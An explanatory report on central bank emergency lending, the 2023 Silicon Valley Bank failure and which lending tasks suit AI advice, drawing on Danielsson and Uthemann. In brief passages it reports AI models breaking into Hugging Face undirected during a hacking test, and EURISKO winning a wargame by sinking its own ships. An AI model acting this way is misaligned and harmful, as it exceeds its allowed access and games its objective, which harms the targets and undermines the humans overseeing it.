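# Relying on AI advice in financial crises and emergency central bank lending

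## Emergency lending by central banks and what AI advice on it would be

In emergency lending, a central bank acts as a lender of last resort by lending cash to one bank, or to many at once, when they can no longer borrow elsewhere. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, describe the role as lending against collateral to a solvent bank that is short of cash, so that the shortage does not make the bank fail and set off a wider crisis. Officials may have only hours to decide on such a loan. They can now ask AI systems for estimates, warnings, summaries and recommendations, and how useful these are depends on the specific decision.

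Banks can run short of cash suddenly because they take deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and put most of the money into loans and securities that pay it back over years. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors on one day. This matters little while withdrawals come at random, but once depositors fear for the bank, they have an incentive to withdraw first, because those who withdraw early get their money in full and those who wait may not. Even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has reason to withdraw if others seem about to.

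A bank might hold $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans and bonds, and owe its depositors $90 million. The $10 million difference is its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses. One day depositors ask for $50 million. The bank pays out its cash and must find another $40 million by the afternoon. If buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar for assets sold in a hurry, it has to sell $50 million of them, and the $10 million loss wipes out its capital. The bank was at first only illiquid, meaning that it lacked cash. The sale has left it on the edge of being insolvent, meaning that it owes more than its assets are worth, even though its borrowers are as likely to repay as they were the day before.

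A central bank can break this sequence by lending the $40 million itself. It takes $50 million of the loans and bonds as collateral, which it may keep if the bank does not repay. It lends 20 percent less than the collateral's value, and this discount, called the haircut, protects it if the collateral turns out to be worth less than expected. The bank pays its depositors without selling anything and keeps its capital. When the panic ends, it repays the loan and takes the collateral back.

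### Bagehot's rule

The standard guidance on such loans comes from *Lombard Street* (1873), a book about the London money market and its panics by Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*. Later economists condensed his advice into the rule that, in a panic, a central bank should lend freely to solvent borrowers, against good collateral, at a high rate. Lending freely shows depositors that they will get their cash, which removes the reason to run. Requiring solvency and good collateral keeps the central bank from lending to banks that would fail anyway. The high rate turns away borrowers who could find money elsewhere and gives those who borrow a reason to repay soon.

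All of this is hard to apply in an afternoon. A bank's solvency depends on the value of thousands of loans that nobody trades, and its latest accounts may be months old. Solvency also depends on whether the central bank lends, because without the loan a solvent bank may have to sell assets at prices low enough to make it insolvent.

Valuing collateral poses a similar difficulty. Asset prices fall in a panic partly because many holders are selling at once. If a central bank values collateral at the day's price and then applies a large haircut, it lends least to the banks that most need cash. If it ignores the fall in prices, it may lend against assets that have permanently lost value.

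Because the rate is high, only a bank with no better offer would pay it, so borrowing from the central bank can look like an admission of trouble. Banks fear that depositors and rivals will find out, and this stigma can lead them to put off borrowing, or preparing to borrow, until it is too late. In the United States, banks borrow through a standing facility called the discount window, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, publishes each loan after two years. Many banks were not ready to use the discount window in 2023. Huberto Ennis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, concluded from these records that "a meaningful proportion of banks still did not have ready access", according to Cyprus Mail's *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (2023). Stigma may be one reason, but setting up and testing access also takes time and staff.

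Lending freely in a crisis leads banks to take more risk later, because they expect to be rescued again. Large depositors who expect a rescue also stop checking where they put their money. Economists call this extra risk-taking moral hazard. A central bank could prevent it by never lending, but then sound banks would fail in runs. In practice, it tries to make a rescue unattractive by applying a haircut to collateral, charging a high interest rate and refusing to lend to insolvent borrowers.

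### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 these difficulties all arose within about 36 hours. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth largest bank in the United States, served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with 41 percent for large banks in general.

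SVB put much of this money into long-dated, government-backed mortgage bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rise, the price of existing fixed-rate bonds falls. By the end of 2022, SVB held bonds that it recorded at $91.3 billion but could have sold for only $76.2 billion. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so the $15.1 billion loss appeared only in the notes to the accounts.

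The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of the bank's failure on 28 April. The preface limits the review to the period up to 8 March, though other chapters give totals for the run and describe how badly the bank had prepared. The hour-by-hour account of the run comes mostly from Scott and Kortje, who draw on press reports and California's order closing the bank.

On Wednesday 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. That evening the rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB's parent company. Silvergate, a bank to cryptocurrency firms, announced the same day that it would close, which unsettled depositors further.

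The run on Silicon Valley Bank began on Thursday 9 March 2023. Venture capital firms told the companies they had invested in to move their money, and founders passed the news on in group chats. By the close of business, customers had asked to withdraw about $42 billion. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts this at almost a quarter of the bank's deposits and almost three times its capital. The Federal Reserve cites estimates that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

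SVB still owned plenty of securities that afternoon but had trouble getting them to a lender in time. Scott and Kortje describe three attempts. SVB first asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion. Federal Home Loan Banks lend to member banks against collateral and raise the money by selling short-term debt, but too little of the day remained to sell that much.

SVB then turned to the Fed, which can create the money it lends. At the end of 2022 SVB had only $5.3 billion of collateral in place there, so it asked the home loan bank to transfer $20 billion of the collateral it held to the Fed. The home loan bank first had to recalculate how much collateral SVB had to leave with it to back existing loans, and it could not finish that day.

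That left the securities with BNY Mellon, the custodian bank that held them for SVB. SVB's request came after BNY Mellon's daily cut-off, and BNY Mellon agreed to an extension. But the transfer had to go over Fedwire, the Fed's transfer system, which closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time. The Fed required a test trade first, but there was no time for one, and the Fed declined to keep the system open. Its Board of Governors in Washington had reportedly not known of the run until 3 p.m. Insurance Journal's *Fed Official Tells Congress Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023) quotes Michael Barr, then the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, telling Congress that staff worked with the bank all afternoon and evening, and through the next morning, to pledge as much collateral as they could. SVB ended Thursday about $958 million overdrawn.

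On Thursday evening and the next morning, SVB told supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that was roughly 85 percent of its deposits. The $20 billion of securities from BNY Mellon reached the Fed on Friday morning. At 8:15 a.m. Pacific time, before the bank opened, the California regulator closed it and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks.

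SVB's accounts do not show clearly whether it was solvent. Scott and Kortje hold that it was, but the California regulator gave both inadequate liquidity and insolvency as grounds for closing it. SVB had equity of about $16 billion. After subtracting the $15.1 billion loss on its bonds, about $0.9 billion remained, in a bank with more than $200 billion of assets. SVB also had $73.6 billion of loans, and if those were worth just over 1 percent less than their stated value, no equity remained. However, SVB would have collected the full amount due on its bonds if it could have held them to maturity, which depended on its depositors and the Fed.

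Whether SVB had enough collateral is an equally close question. Scott and Kortje estimate that SVB needed to borrow about $101 billion to meet all the withdrawals. If the Fed had accepted the bonds at market value with a 5 percent haircut and the loans with a 30 percent haircut, figures chosen only for illustration, SVB could have borrowed about $124 billion. With a 70 percent haircut on the loans, it could have borrowed about $94 billion, which is not enough. Neither total allows for the collateral SVB needed to keep behind its existing $13 billion debt to the home loan bank. Barr told the Senate that SVB "did not have enough cash or collateral", but Scott and Kortje point out that the Fed has not published the calculation behind that statement.

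The Federal Reserve concluded that better preparation for borrowing would probably not have saved SVB, though it could have made the failure more orderly. Scott and Kortje think an effective lender of last resort might have avoided much of the cost. The two positions are partly about different loans. Another $20 billion on Thursday night would have covered the overdraft but left most of the withdrawals queued for Friday unpaid. A loan of $100 billion might have ended the run, but only if the Fed had been willing to value a large part of SVB's loan book overnight and take it as collateral.

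Later events give some support to the Fed's caution. Signature Bank in New York lost 20 percent of its deposits on 10 March. The Fed kept Fedwire open late for Signature and lent to it, but the state regulator still closed the bank on 12 March. First Republic Bank borrowed up to $109 billion from the discount window and survived until 1 May, paying more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its assets. But SVB's failure had already frightened both banks' depositors, so neither case shows what a large loan to SVB on 9 March would have done.

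### Six decisions

The events of that week contain the decisions that officials face in almost any emergency loan:

- Is the bank solvent? For SVB the answer turned on about 1 percent of the value of its loans, and on whether the run would stop.
- How much should the central bank lend? SVB asked for $20 billion on Thursday afternoon. By Friday morning it needed about five times as much.
- Against what collateral? Officials choose which assets to accept and what haircut to take. The Fed refused some of Signature's loans because the borrowers had foreign partners.
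- On what terms? These include the interest rate, the length of the loan and the price at which the central bank values the collateral.
- How should the authorities announce it? The inspector general's office counted SVB's own poor communication of its capital plan among the causes of the run.
- What will the decision do to other banks? Scott and Kortje count runs on 21 further banks after SVB closed.

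The law also fixes who must approve a loan, which can use up part of the time available.

Officials have to settle these matters together, because a larger haircut reduces the amount a bank can borrow, and a smaller loan may fail to calm depositors, who then withdraw more. The Fed's response over the following weekend shows how far officials can depart from Bagehot's rule when their main concern is the effect on other banks. On 12 March it opened a new facility, the Bank Term Funding Program. In testimony later that month, the Federal Reserve (2023) said the program offered loans of up to one year against safe government-backed securities, valued at par (their face value) regardless of their market price. Had all of SVB's long-dated bonds qualified, they would have supported a loan of roughly $91 billion, a fifth more than their market price. A haircut, which protects the lender against a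 fall in prices, would have kept the loan below that price.

The authorities also guaranteed every deposit at SVB and Signature, whatever its size. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports that the FDIC and the Fed judged more runs likely without this step (GAO 2023). The guarantee is also a standard source of moral hazard, because large depositors who had not looked closely at SVB lost nothing. Meanwhile, borrowing at the discount window rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March, according to the Richmond Fed.

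### What counts as AI advice

AI advice is an estimate, ranking, explanation or recommendation that an AI system gives to the person making a decision. The system may be a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, or a language model, which reads and writes text. Suppose a regional bank has lost a fifth of its deposits since the morning. At 2 p.m. it calls its central bank and asks for a loan by 6 p.m.

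A model trained on payment records might estimate the next day's withdrawals at $8 billion, or the chance that the bank is insolvent at 15 percent. Such estimates are uncertain, and they look firmer than the assumptions behind them. SVB ran conventional stress tests, which modeled how much cash it would need if depositors left, and at the end of August 2022 these showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) records that in October management changed two sets of assumptions, which lowered the cash required by about $8 billion and $5 billion, although the bank had no more cash than before. Supervisors were also coming to doubt the bank's assumption that many depositors would take more than a month to leave. A quarter of the deposits eventually left in one day.

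A ranking orders banks by risk, and a flag marks one of them for attention. A model might list the thirty banks whose depositors seem most likely to run next. Officials would learn where to look, though not what is wrong at each bank or how much it needs, and even a correct list would be of little use if nobody had to act on it. The Fed had simple versions of this before SVB failed. A special report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital, and SVB began to fail a quarterly liquidity screen late that year. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* judged the surveillance work sound on the whole but could not establish how it had influenced supervision, and noted that it had not considered a very rapid outflow of deposits. The Federal Reserve OIG later recommended that the Fed reassess the risk models it used to decide how closely to examine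 regional banks, particularly those with fast growth or a narrow business.

A language model can also write a summary or explanation. It might condense the caller's examination reports, loan agreements and custody contracts into a single page showing where the collateral is, who else has a claim on it, and when each transfer system closes. This could save an hour of searching. But the page could leave out important facts or repeat misleading words. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and a short summary would have had to drop most of them. Both the bank and its supervisors called the 30-day shortfall "operational", which made a breach of the liquidity rules sound like a paperwork problem. A summary that copied the word would have passed the misjudgement on to people with no time to read the original.

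A recommendation names an action, such as lending the bank on the telephone up to $6 billion overnight against government bonds, with a 5 percent haircut, and announcing the loan before markets open. To recommend this, a system must combine several estimates with a judgement about whether, for example, a possible loss to the central bank matters more than a possible run on other banks. That is a judgement about public policy, and officials who receive only the recommendation may not notice that someone has already made it for them.

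These outputs are advice only as long as a person decides what to do with them. If software releases the money once a model's figure crosses a set threshold, the central bank has automated the loan, and whoever chose the threshold made the human decision earlier. An official who approves each recommendation within seconds is technically receiving advice, but the outcome will differ little from automatic lending. Older systems without AI raise the same issue. Fedwire's 7 p.m. closing time was an automatic rule that officials could override, and they did so for Signature but not for SVB.

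Much of what went wrong on 9 March could not have been fixed by advice given that day. A better forecast of withdrawals or an earlier assessment of SVB's solvency might have brought the Board of Governors in before mid-afternoon, but SVB would still have had to move $20 billion of securities through a system that was about to close. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB had never tested its access to the discount window and could not move securities there quickly from its custodian or the home loan bank. SVB needed to test its access and prepare for such transfers months earlier, when an AI warning or summary might have prompted someone to do so.

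### The Vienna conference of October 2026

Central bankers have begun to ask whether Bagehot's dictum needs rewording. On 5 October 2026 Austria's central bank held a conference in Vienna with several partners, including SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, and the Yale Program on Financial Stability. The programme, OeNB's *New challenges in safeguarding financial stability and managing financial crises* (2026), included a panel called "Bagehot revisited" on whether digital finance, the adoption of AI and experience since the 2008 crisis make it necessary to restate the dictum and adjust the frameworks for emergency lending. SUERF (2026) listed Victoria Saporta of the Bank of England, Sharon Donnery of the European Central Bank and Andrew Metrick of Yale among the panellists. Another panel discussed the prospect of faster, larger and more frequent digital runs, which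 AI could speed up further. Pablo Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, gave the annual lecture, *The role of central banks in managing financial crises* (Hernández de Cos, 2026).

The bank runs of 2023 are not clear evidence that digital finance makes runs faster. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, lost 30 percent of its deposits over ten days in 1984, and SVB lost nearly as large a share in one day. But the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) found little sign that the technology of the time had slowed depositors in 1984 or 2008. The larger difference was that the depositors of 2023 knew one another or were in the same line of business, and so withdrew their money together. If that is right, a central bank preparing for fast runs needs to know who a bank's depositors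 are at least as much as how quickly they can move money.

AI affects a different part of the rule, which is how a central bank applies it. Bagehot's conditions require lending to solvent banks against good collateral, but they don't specify how to identify those banks and assets. A central bank can rely partly on a model for these judgements without changing the rule, but it has to know which of the six decisions a model can help with.

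## Choosing which crisis questions to put to an AI system

AI suits some of the work behind an emergency loan much better than other parts, and a central bank has to sort the tasks before a crisis starts. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, propose six questions for doing this. Jon Danielsson directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann is a researcher at the Bank of Canada. Their questions apply to any task in financial policy:

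- **Data.** Does the system have enough data to learn from, or does the answer depend on things that no training dataset contains?
- **Mutability.** Are the rules fixed, or does the authority change them in response to events?
- **Objectives.** Can people give the system clear objectives and check its actions against them?
- **Authority.** Could one official make the decision, does it need a committee, or must many institutions decide together?
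- **Responsibility.** Is it clear which people are responsible for any damage? (The authors also ask whether AI in private firms makes misconduct harder to trace.)
- **Consequences.** Would a mistake be small, large but manageable, or catastrophic?

Danielsson and Uthemann then rate the tasks of financial authorities on each question. Five of the seven tasks concern ordinary supervision and bank failures. The other two concern crime and terrorism, and attacks by nation states.

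| Task | Data | Mutability | Objectives | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very low | Clear | Single | Mostly clear | Small |
| Risk management at individual firms, routine forecasting | Ample | Very low | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly single | Mostly clear | Moderate |
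| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Full | Complex | Multiple | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Full | Complex and conflicting | Multiple and international | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

A fraud model learns from many past cases under rules that hardly change, and staff can usually correct its mistakes. In a column reprinted by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the two economists put chess at the favourable end of this scale because its rules are fixed and a program can create its own training data by playing. A systemic crisis is at the unfavourable end on all six questions.

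The table has no weights or pass mark, so when a task has ample data but severe consequences, officials have to decide which should count for more. They may also not know which row applies. SVB's run began as one bank's problem and within three days threatened many others.

### The questions applied to emergency lending

Danielsson and Uthemann do not rate the separate tasks within an emergency loan. A central bank could rate six of them like this, though one with better data or clearer laws might reach different answers:

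| Task | Data | Mutability | Objective | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing collateral | Ample for traded bonds, limited for loans | Low | Clear | One department | Clear | Moderate | Calculate values, recommend haircuts on traded bonds |
| Projecting outflows | Ample for calm days, rare for runs | Partial | Clear | One department | Mostly clear | Severe | Calculate a range |
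| Mapping exposures | Ample, but split between authorities | Low | Clear | Several authorities | Mostly clear | Moderate | Calculate |
| Retrieving precedents | Limited | Low | Clear | One department | Clear | Small if staff check the originals | Summarise |
| Judging solvency | Limited | Partial | Mostly clear | Committee | Often unclear | Severe | Calculate a range, give no verdict |
| Choosing whom to save | Very rare | Full | Conflicting | Central bank, ministers and others | Unclear | Very severe | Stay out |

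A model can value thousands of loans in an evening by comparing them with similar loans that have a repayment record. For government bonds, which trade every day, it can also recommend a haircut. Officials should set the haircut on a loan book themselves, because it can determine whether a bank can borrow enough to meet its withdrawals, as it might have for SVB. The argument for having the model recommend this haircut too is that two banks that call on the same night with the same kind of loans should get the same one.

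Outflows are harder to project. Payment records let a model update its figure every few minutes, but it has few past bank runs to learn from, and depositors react to what the central bank does. Danielsson and Uthemann link this reaction to the Lucas critique, the argument that patterns in past data may break when policy changes because people adapt to the policy. They think AI can partly overcome the problem if its training data include similar policy changes. A central bank should therefore ask for two ranges, one assuming that it lends and one assuming that it does not. Without AI, officials would have to rely on their own guess or on the bank's figure, and SVB's figure rose fivefold overnight.

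To map exposures, a central bank needs to know who has lent to whom. This is mostly a matter of matching records, which AI does well, but often no single authority holds all the records. Danielsson and Uthemann note that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the securities built from bundles of loans. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, suggest federated learning, in which each authority trains a shared model on its own computers and passes on only the model's weights (its learned numerical settings). This keeps the data confidential because others are unlikely to be able to reconstruct them from the weights. For the same reason, an official cannot learn from the weights that one bank owes another $3 billion, so mapping exposures still requires a legal agreement to share the records. Without one,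 it might be better not to use AI for this task, since a map with large gaps can look complete.

Because precedents are mostly text, a language model can search old loan files and legal opinions for, for example, every case in which the central bank accepted loans with a foreign co-borrower, and summarise what it did. It could also recommend the precedent that fits best, but earlier rescues took place under other laws and governments, and Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the goals of those rescues carry over. If the summary links to the original documents, a lawyer can check whether the cases are alike.

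Silicon Valley Bank shows why an AI model should not give a yes-or-no verdict on solvency. After its bond losses, the bank had so little equity left that a 2 percent error in valuing its loans could have changed the verdict. Officials would learn more from a range of estimates and the assumptions behind it than from the word "solvent". The best reason to ask for a verdict anyway is that supervisors who missed a bank's problems may be slow to call it insolvent.

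Choosing whom to save means deciding who bears losses, and a model has no legitimate authority to do that. It can still calculate what each option would cost. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI could also look for the cheapest way to resolve a failed bank, which is reasonable for a small bank with few ties to others. In their 2025 paper, they also propose a system that would test interventions during market stress and carry out the best one, with or without human supervision. They expect runs driven by private AI to be too fast for committees to handle. The proposed system is hard to reconcile with their own ratings, which are worst for such crises.

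### AI wrong-way risk

In finance, wrong-way risk means that people do more of a risky activity as it becomes riskier. Danielsson and Uthemann use the term AI wrong-way risk for the danger that AI is least reliable when the decision matters most.

Reliance on an AI system builds up gradually. A central bank might first use one to check banks' regular returns for errors. The system does this well because it has many examples and staff soon notice its mistakes. After a year or two they check it less often, and managers ask it to rank banks by risk. When that also seems to work, they ask it to project withdrawals. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this with the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. When a run begins that differs from anything in the data, officials turn to a system they came to trust on other work, and its answers may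 sound as confident as before.

An AI system with a good overall record can still be wrong in a crisis. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, describes financial firms as pursuing profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day. A model that predicted their behaviour correctly on all the ordinary days would be 99.9 percent accurate even if it were wrong on the only day when a central bank had to lend.

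Danielsson adds that authorities are likely to buy the same few models as the firms they supervise. If a shared model fails to detect a weakness, the bank and its supervisor both miss it, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation. A central bank gains little from consulting a second system if both systems were trained on much the same data.

This argument rests on how rare crises are and how trust tends to grow. Danielsson and Uthemann did not test AI systems in crises or measure how much officials came to rely on them. They conclude that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors in preventing crises, but they do not claim that humans do better.

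Part of the argument is out of date. The 2023 paper, in its revised version of June 2024, described AI as poor at extrapolation and intuition, but AI can clearly solve some problems that it has not seen before. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, cites a Google system that took two days over a question about drug-resistant bacteria on which researchers at Imperial College had worked for years. It produced five valid hypotheses, one of them new. His 2026 slides describe two OpenAI models that, during a test of hacking ability, found an unknown software flaw and used it to break into the company Hugging Face with no human directing them. Scientists can check a hypothesis in the laboratory, and an attack on software either works or fails, but officials cannot make a loan to see whether it stops a bank's depositors from running and then take it back if it doesn't.

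Wrong-way risk also depends more on the task than on the date. A custody contract's wording doesn't change on the day of a run, so a system that reads such contracts well should still do so. Projecting withdrawals is a different task that day because depositors have changed their behaviour. A central bank can limit the risk by keeping a separate record of the system's performance on each task. Five years of finding errors in returns would then not count as evidence that the same system can project a run.

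### Objectives that officials settle during the crisis

In the six questions, unclear objectives are a reason for caution. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that, before the worst crises, authorities can state their objectives only in very general terms, such as preventing the failure of systemically important banks. What that requires depends on facts and interests that emerge during the crisis. Governments may also change the law partway through, and Danielsson and Uthemann cite Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse in 2023 as an example. Political leaders usually take charge at that point, since only they have the legitimacy to override the law or move large sums from one group to another. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, published in World Commerce Review, makes the same argument and says that if authorities had known their objectives beforehand, they would have had the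 right laws in place and the crisis would probably not have happened.

That last step goes too far, because a government can know what it wants and still lack the votes or the money to prepare for it. The general point is more convincing. For example, a system asked on the Thursday of SVB's run to protect the Fed from losses would have been working on the wrong problem by Sunday, when the authorities were trying to stop runs on other banks.

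Officials could still state provisional objectives and change them as they go. Suppose a loan has an expected loss of $500 million and would lower the chance of runs on other banks from 30 percent to 10 percent. The loan is worth making if preventing those runs would save the economy more than $2.5 billion, which is $500 million divided by the 20-percentage-point reduction in risk. An AI system can calculate this threshold without knowing how much officials care about the other banks. Officials can then debate whether the damage would exceed $2.5 billion. If the finance minister insists on a smaller expected loss, the system can repeat the calculation in seconds.

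A provisional objective can leave out something that everyone takes for granted. Danielsson and Uthemann recall EURISKO, an AI program from the 1980s that won a naval wargame partly by sinking its own slowest ships, which nobody had told it not to do, so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. A lending system told only to avoid losses for the central bank could meet that objective by advising against every loan. Provisional objectives also work best for comparing options that officials already have, but some creative solutions are found in the middle of a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Sweden in 1992, where the authorities dealt with failing banks by separating their good assets from their bad ones.

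Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that human advisers face much the same difficulty, since both people and AI make more mistakes when events are rare and objectives change. An earlier VoxEU column distinguished more sharply between the two, arguing that humans can adjust their objectives while an imagined AI central banker called BoB cannot. That is true of a program built to maximise one fixed quantity, but less true of a language model, which an official can give a new objective mid-conversation.

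The stronger difference is between a single adviser and a group. In the worst crises, central bankers, ministers, judges and bankers meet and share information they had kept confidential. Each has different training and interests, and they can settle on a goal that none of them had at the start. Neither an AI system nor a lone economist with a spreadsheet can replace that process, but both can supply it with estimates. The economist may also have heard how a bank's chief executive sounded on the telephone, which no dataset contains.

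### What central banks use AI for now

Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three-quarters of 35 institutions used AI in supervision, up from 24.2 percent in 2025. They mostly used it to summarise and prepare documents, though 45.7 percent also analysed data with it, according to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026). Risk departments used AI less. In Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* (2026), 39.6 percent of 48 respondents used no AI, and the rest used it mainly for research, drafting and transcription.

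Fewer institutions use AI for work close to a lending decision. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 regulators and found that 81 percent were still exploring or piloting AI or made very limited use of it. About 20 percent used or piloted it to monitor systemic risk, and 17 percent did so for solvency, liquidity and other prudential risks. Only 5 of the 89 regulators who answered about prudential risks had a system in full use for them, and 4 of 98 had one for stress tests of the whole financial system.

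Adoption looks higher in Asia and the Pacific. In *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), a survey by the SEACEN Centre, a regional training and research centre, 17 of 19 central banks said they used AI. Eight used it in supervision, five for early warning and five for stress testing. The survey counted pilots and small experiments, and its definition of AI included older systems that follow hand-written rules, so these figures do not show that 17 central banks depend on AI for important decisions.

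The Bank of Canada's use of AI is more established. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes models that estimate current economic growth from payments data, and a working system that looks for anomalies in the data that financial institutions send to their regulators. Staff have also developed a method for monitoring transactions in Canada's high-value payment system in real time. A central bank could adapt such tools to watch for the start of a run. The work these tools do resembles the calculating tasks in an emergency loan. The paper also warns against relying too much on automated decisions.

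None of these sources documents a central bank using AI in an actual emergency lending decision, so the arguments for and against AI advice in such decisions rest on evidence from other tasks. The Cambridge survey's results cannot rule out such use, because emergency lending was not among the 28 uses it covered.

### Unapproved use by staff

Staff may use AI for a task even after a central bank has decided against it. Daníelsson's 2025 slides call this shadow AI and describe employees who consult ChatGPT or Claude without permission, upload confidential data and receive unvetted advice. He thinks institutions cannot prevent this entirely. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, also finds that officials often use AI informally and that access to the tools is growing faster than guidance on them.

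Officials are most tempted to use an unapproved AI system in an emergency. An official with two hours to read a 300-page custody agreement may paste it into a public chatbot, along with a note explaining why it matters. The note might name the bank that has asked for a loan, and if that leaked, it could start a run. Even if nothing leaks, the chatbot's summary may end up in a memo to the governor, who will not know that an unapproved system wrote part of it or that nobody checked it against the agreement.

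A ban alone still leaves that official with 300 pages and two hours to read them. The central banks in the SEACEN survey report other controls, including classifying data by sensitivity, masking confidential details and monitoring the use of outside AI tools. One is building an internal system instead of buying access to an outside service. For emergency lending, staff need a tool already approved to hold the relevant contracts and examination reports, and they need to have used it before the crisis. The central bank should also require them to mark any AI-written passage in a memo, so that whoever approves the loan can ask for the original document.

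## Testing whether a model trained mostly on calm periods holds in a crisis

Before a central bank approves an AI system for emergency lending, it has to find out whether the system works in a crisis. A good record on ordinary days may not carry over, for three reasons:

- **Scarcity.** The data contain few crises. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database maintained by Laeven and Valencia, in which a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43.
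- **Distribution shift.** Conditions differ from those the model learned from. A model trained on banks with many small depositors would have learned little about start-ups like SVB's customers.
- **The Lucas critique.** People adapt when policy changes. After the deposit guarantees of March 2023, a model trained on earlier runs might overestimate how many large depositors would leave the next troubled bank.

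When data are scarce, more data from the past helps, as long as the world has stayed the same. Distribution shift requires data from the new conditions. Even those data may not address the Lucas critique, because the policy that changes people's behaviour may be one the central bank is about to announce.

### How a fire sale breaks the pattern

A model can also fail because market participants react to one another. Danielsson and Uthemann call the risk from these reactions endogenous, and it mostly stays hidden until a crisis. They distinguish it from exogenous risk, which analysts measure from past prices as if price movements were shocks from outside the market.

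A fire sale, in which owners have to sell quickly at low prices, shows the difference. Suppose ten investment funds each hold $10 billion of the same bond, bought with $9 billion of borrowed money and $1 billion of their own. Their lenders limit each fund's holdings to ten times its own money. In calm years, only one fund at a time has had to sell, and the others have bought. A model trained on those years has learned that $9 billion of sales lowers the price by about 0.5 percent.

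Then bad news lowers the price by 1 percent. Each fund loses $0.1 billion, which leaves it with $0.9 billion of its own money and a limit of $9 billion of bonds, so it has to sell $0.9 billion of bonds. All ten funds do this on the same day, and the model predicts that their $9 billion of sales will lower the price by another 0.5 percent. But the usual buyers are now sellers, and the price falls by 3 percent. Each fund now has $0.63 billion of its own money and a limit of $6.3 billion, so it has to sell another $2.4 billion of bonds. The second wave of selling is almost three times as large as the first, although there has been no further bad news.

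The model's figure was correct for the years it came from, but it depended on other funds having money to spend, which the price data did not record. A test on randomly chosen days from those years would not have revealed this dependence.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI will help identify some endogenous risk. But they expect AI systems that trade with one another to face the same problem as people, because selling first is often rational, and they think markets run by AI might be more prone to this problem.

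### How much a perfect record proves

Suppose a central bank tests a model on 20 past crises and the model flags every one. A model that misses 14 percent of crises would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging all 20, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. The bank therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. If a model flags all *n* crises in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

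| Independent crises, all caught | Highest miss rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If each country averages one crisis every 43 years, a group of 40 countries would need about 22 years to produce 20 crises and about 63 years to produce 59. Banks, laws and markets change a great deal in 63 years, so going further back to find more crises also increases distribution shift.

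The calculation also assumes that the crises are independent, and real crises are not. In 2008 banks in several countries had bought similar mortgage securities and borrowed in the same markets, so they got into trouble together. Suppose the 20 crises came in four international waves, and the crises within each wave were nearly identical. The model would then have passed closer to four tests than 20, and its miss rate could be as high as 53 percent. The right figure is probably between that and the one for 20 independent crises.

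The test has to count false alarms as well as missed crises, because a model that always raises the alarm will catch every crisis. A typical country has 42 calm years for each crisis, so a model that flags every crisis but also 5 percent of calm years would raise about two false alarms for each real one. Danielsson and Uthemann expect most warnings from a system that monitors everything to be false.

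Because there have been so few crises, a complicated model can easily learn patterns that were only coincidences. *Are Crises Predictable?* (2020), a review of early-warning systems, cites a broad comparison of models on data they had not seen. In that comparison, logit regression, a standard statistical method that turns a few indicators into a probability, predicted banking crises fairly well, while the machine-learning models still needed work. AI has improved enormously since then, but there have not been many more banking crises to train it on, so a simple method is still worth including in the test for comparison.

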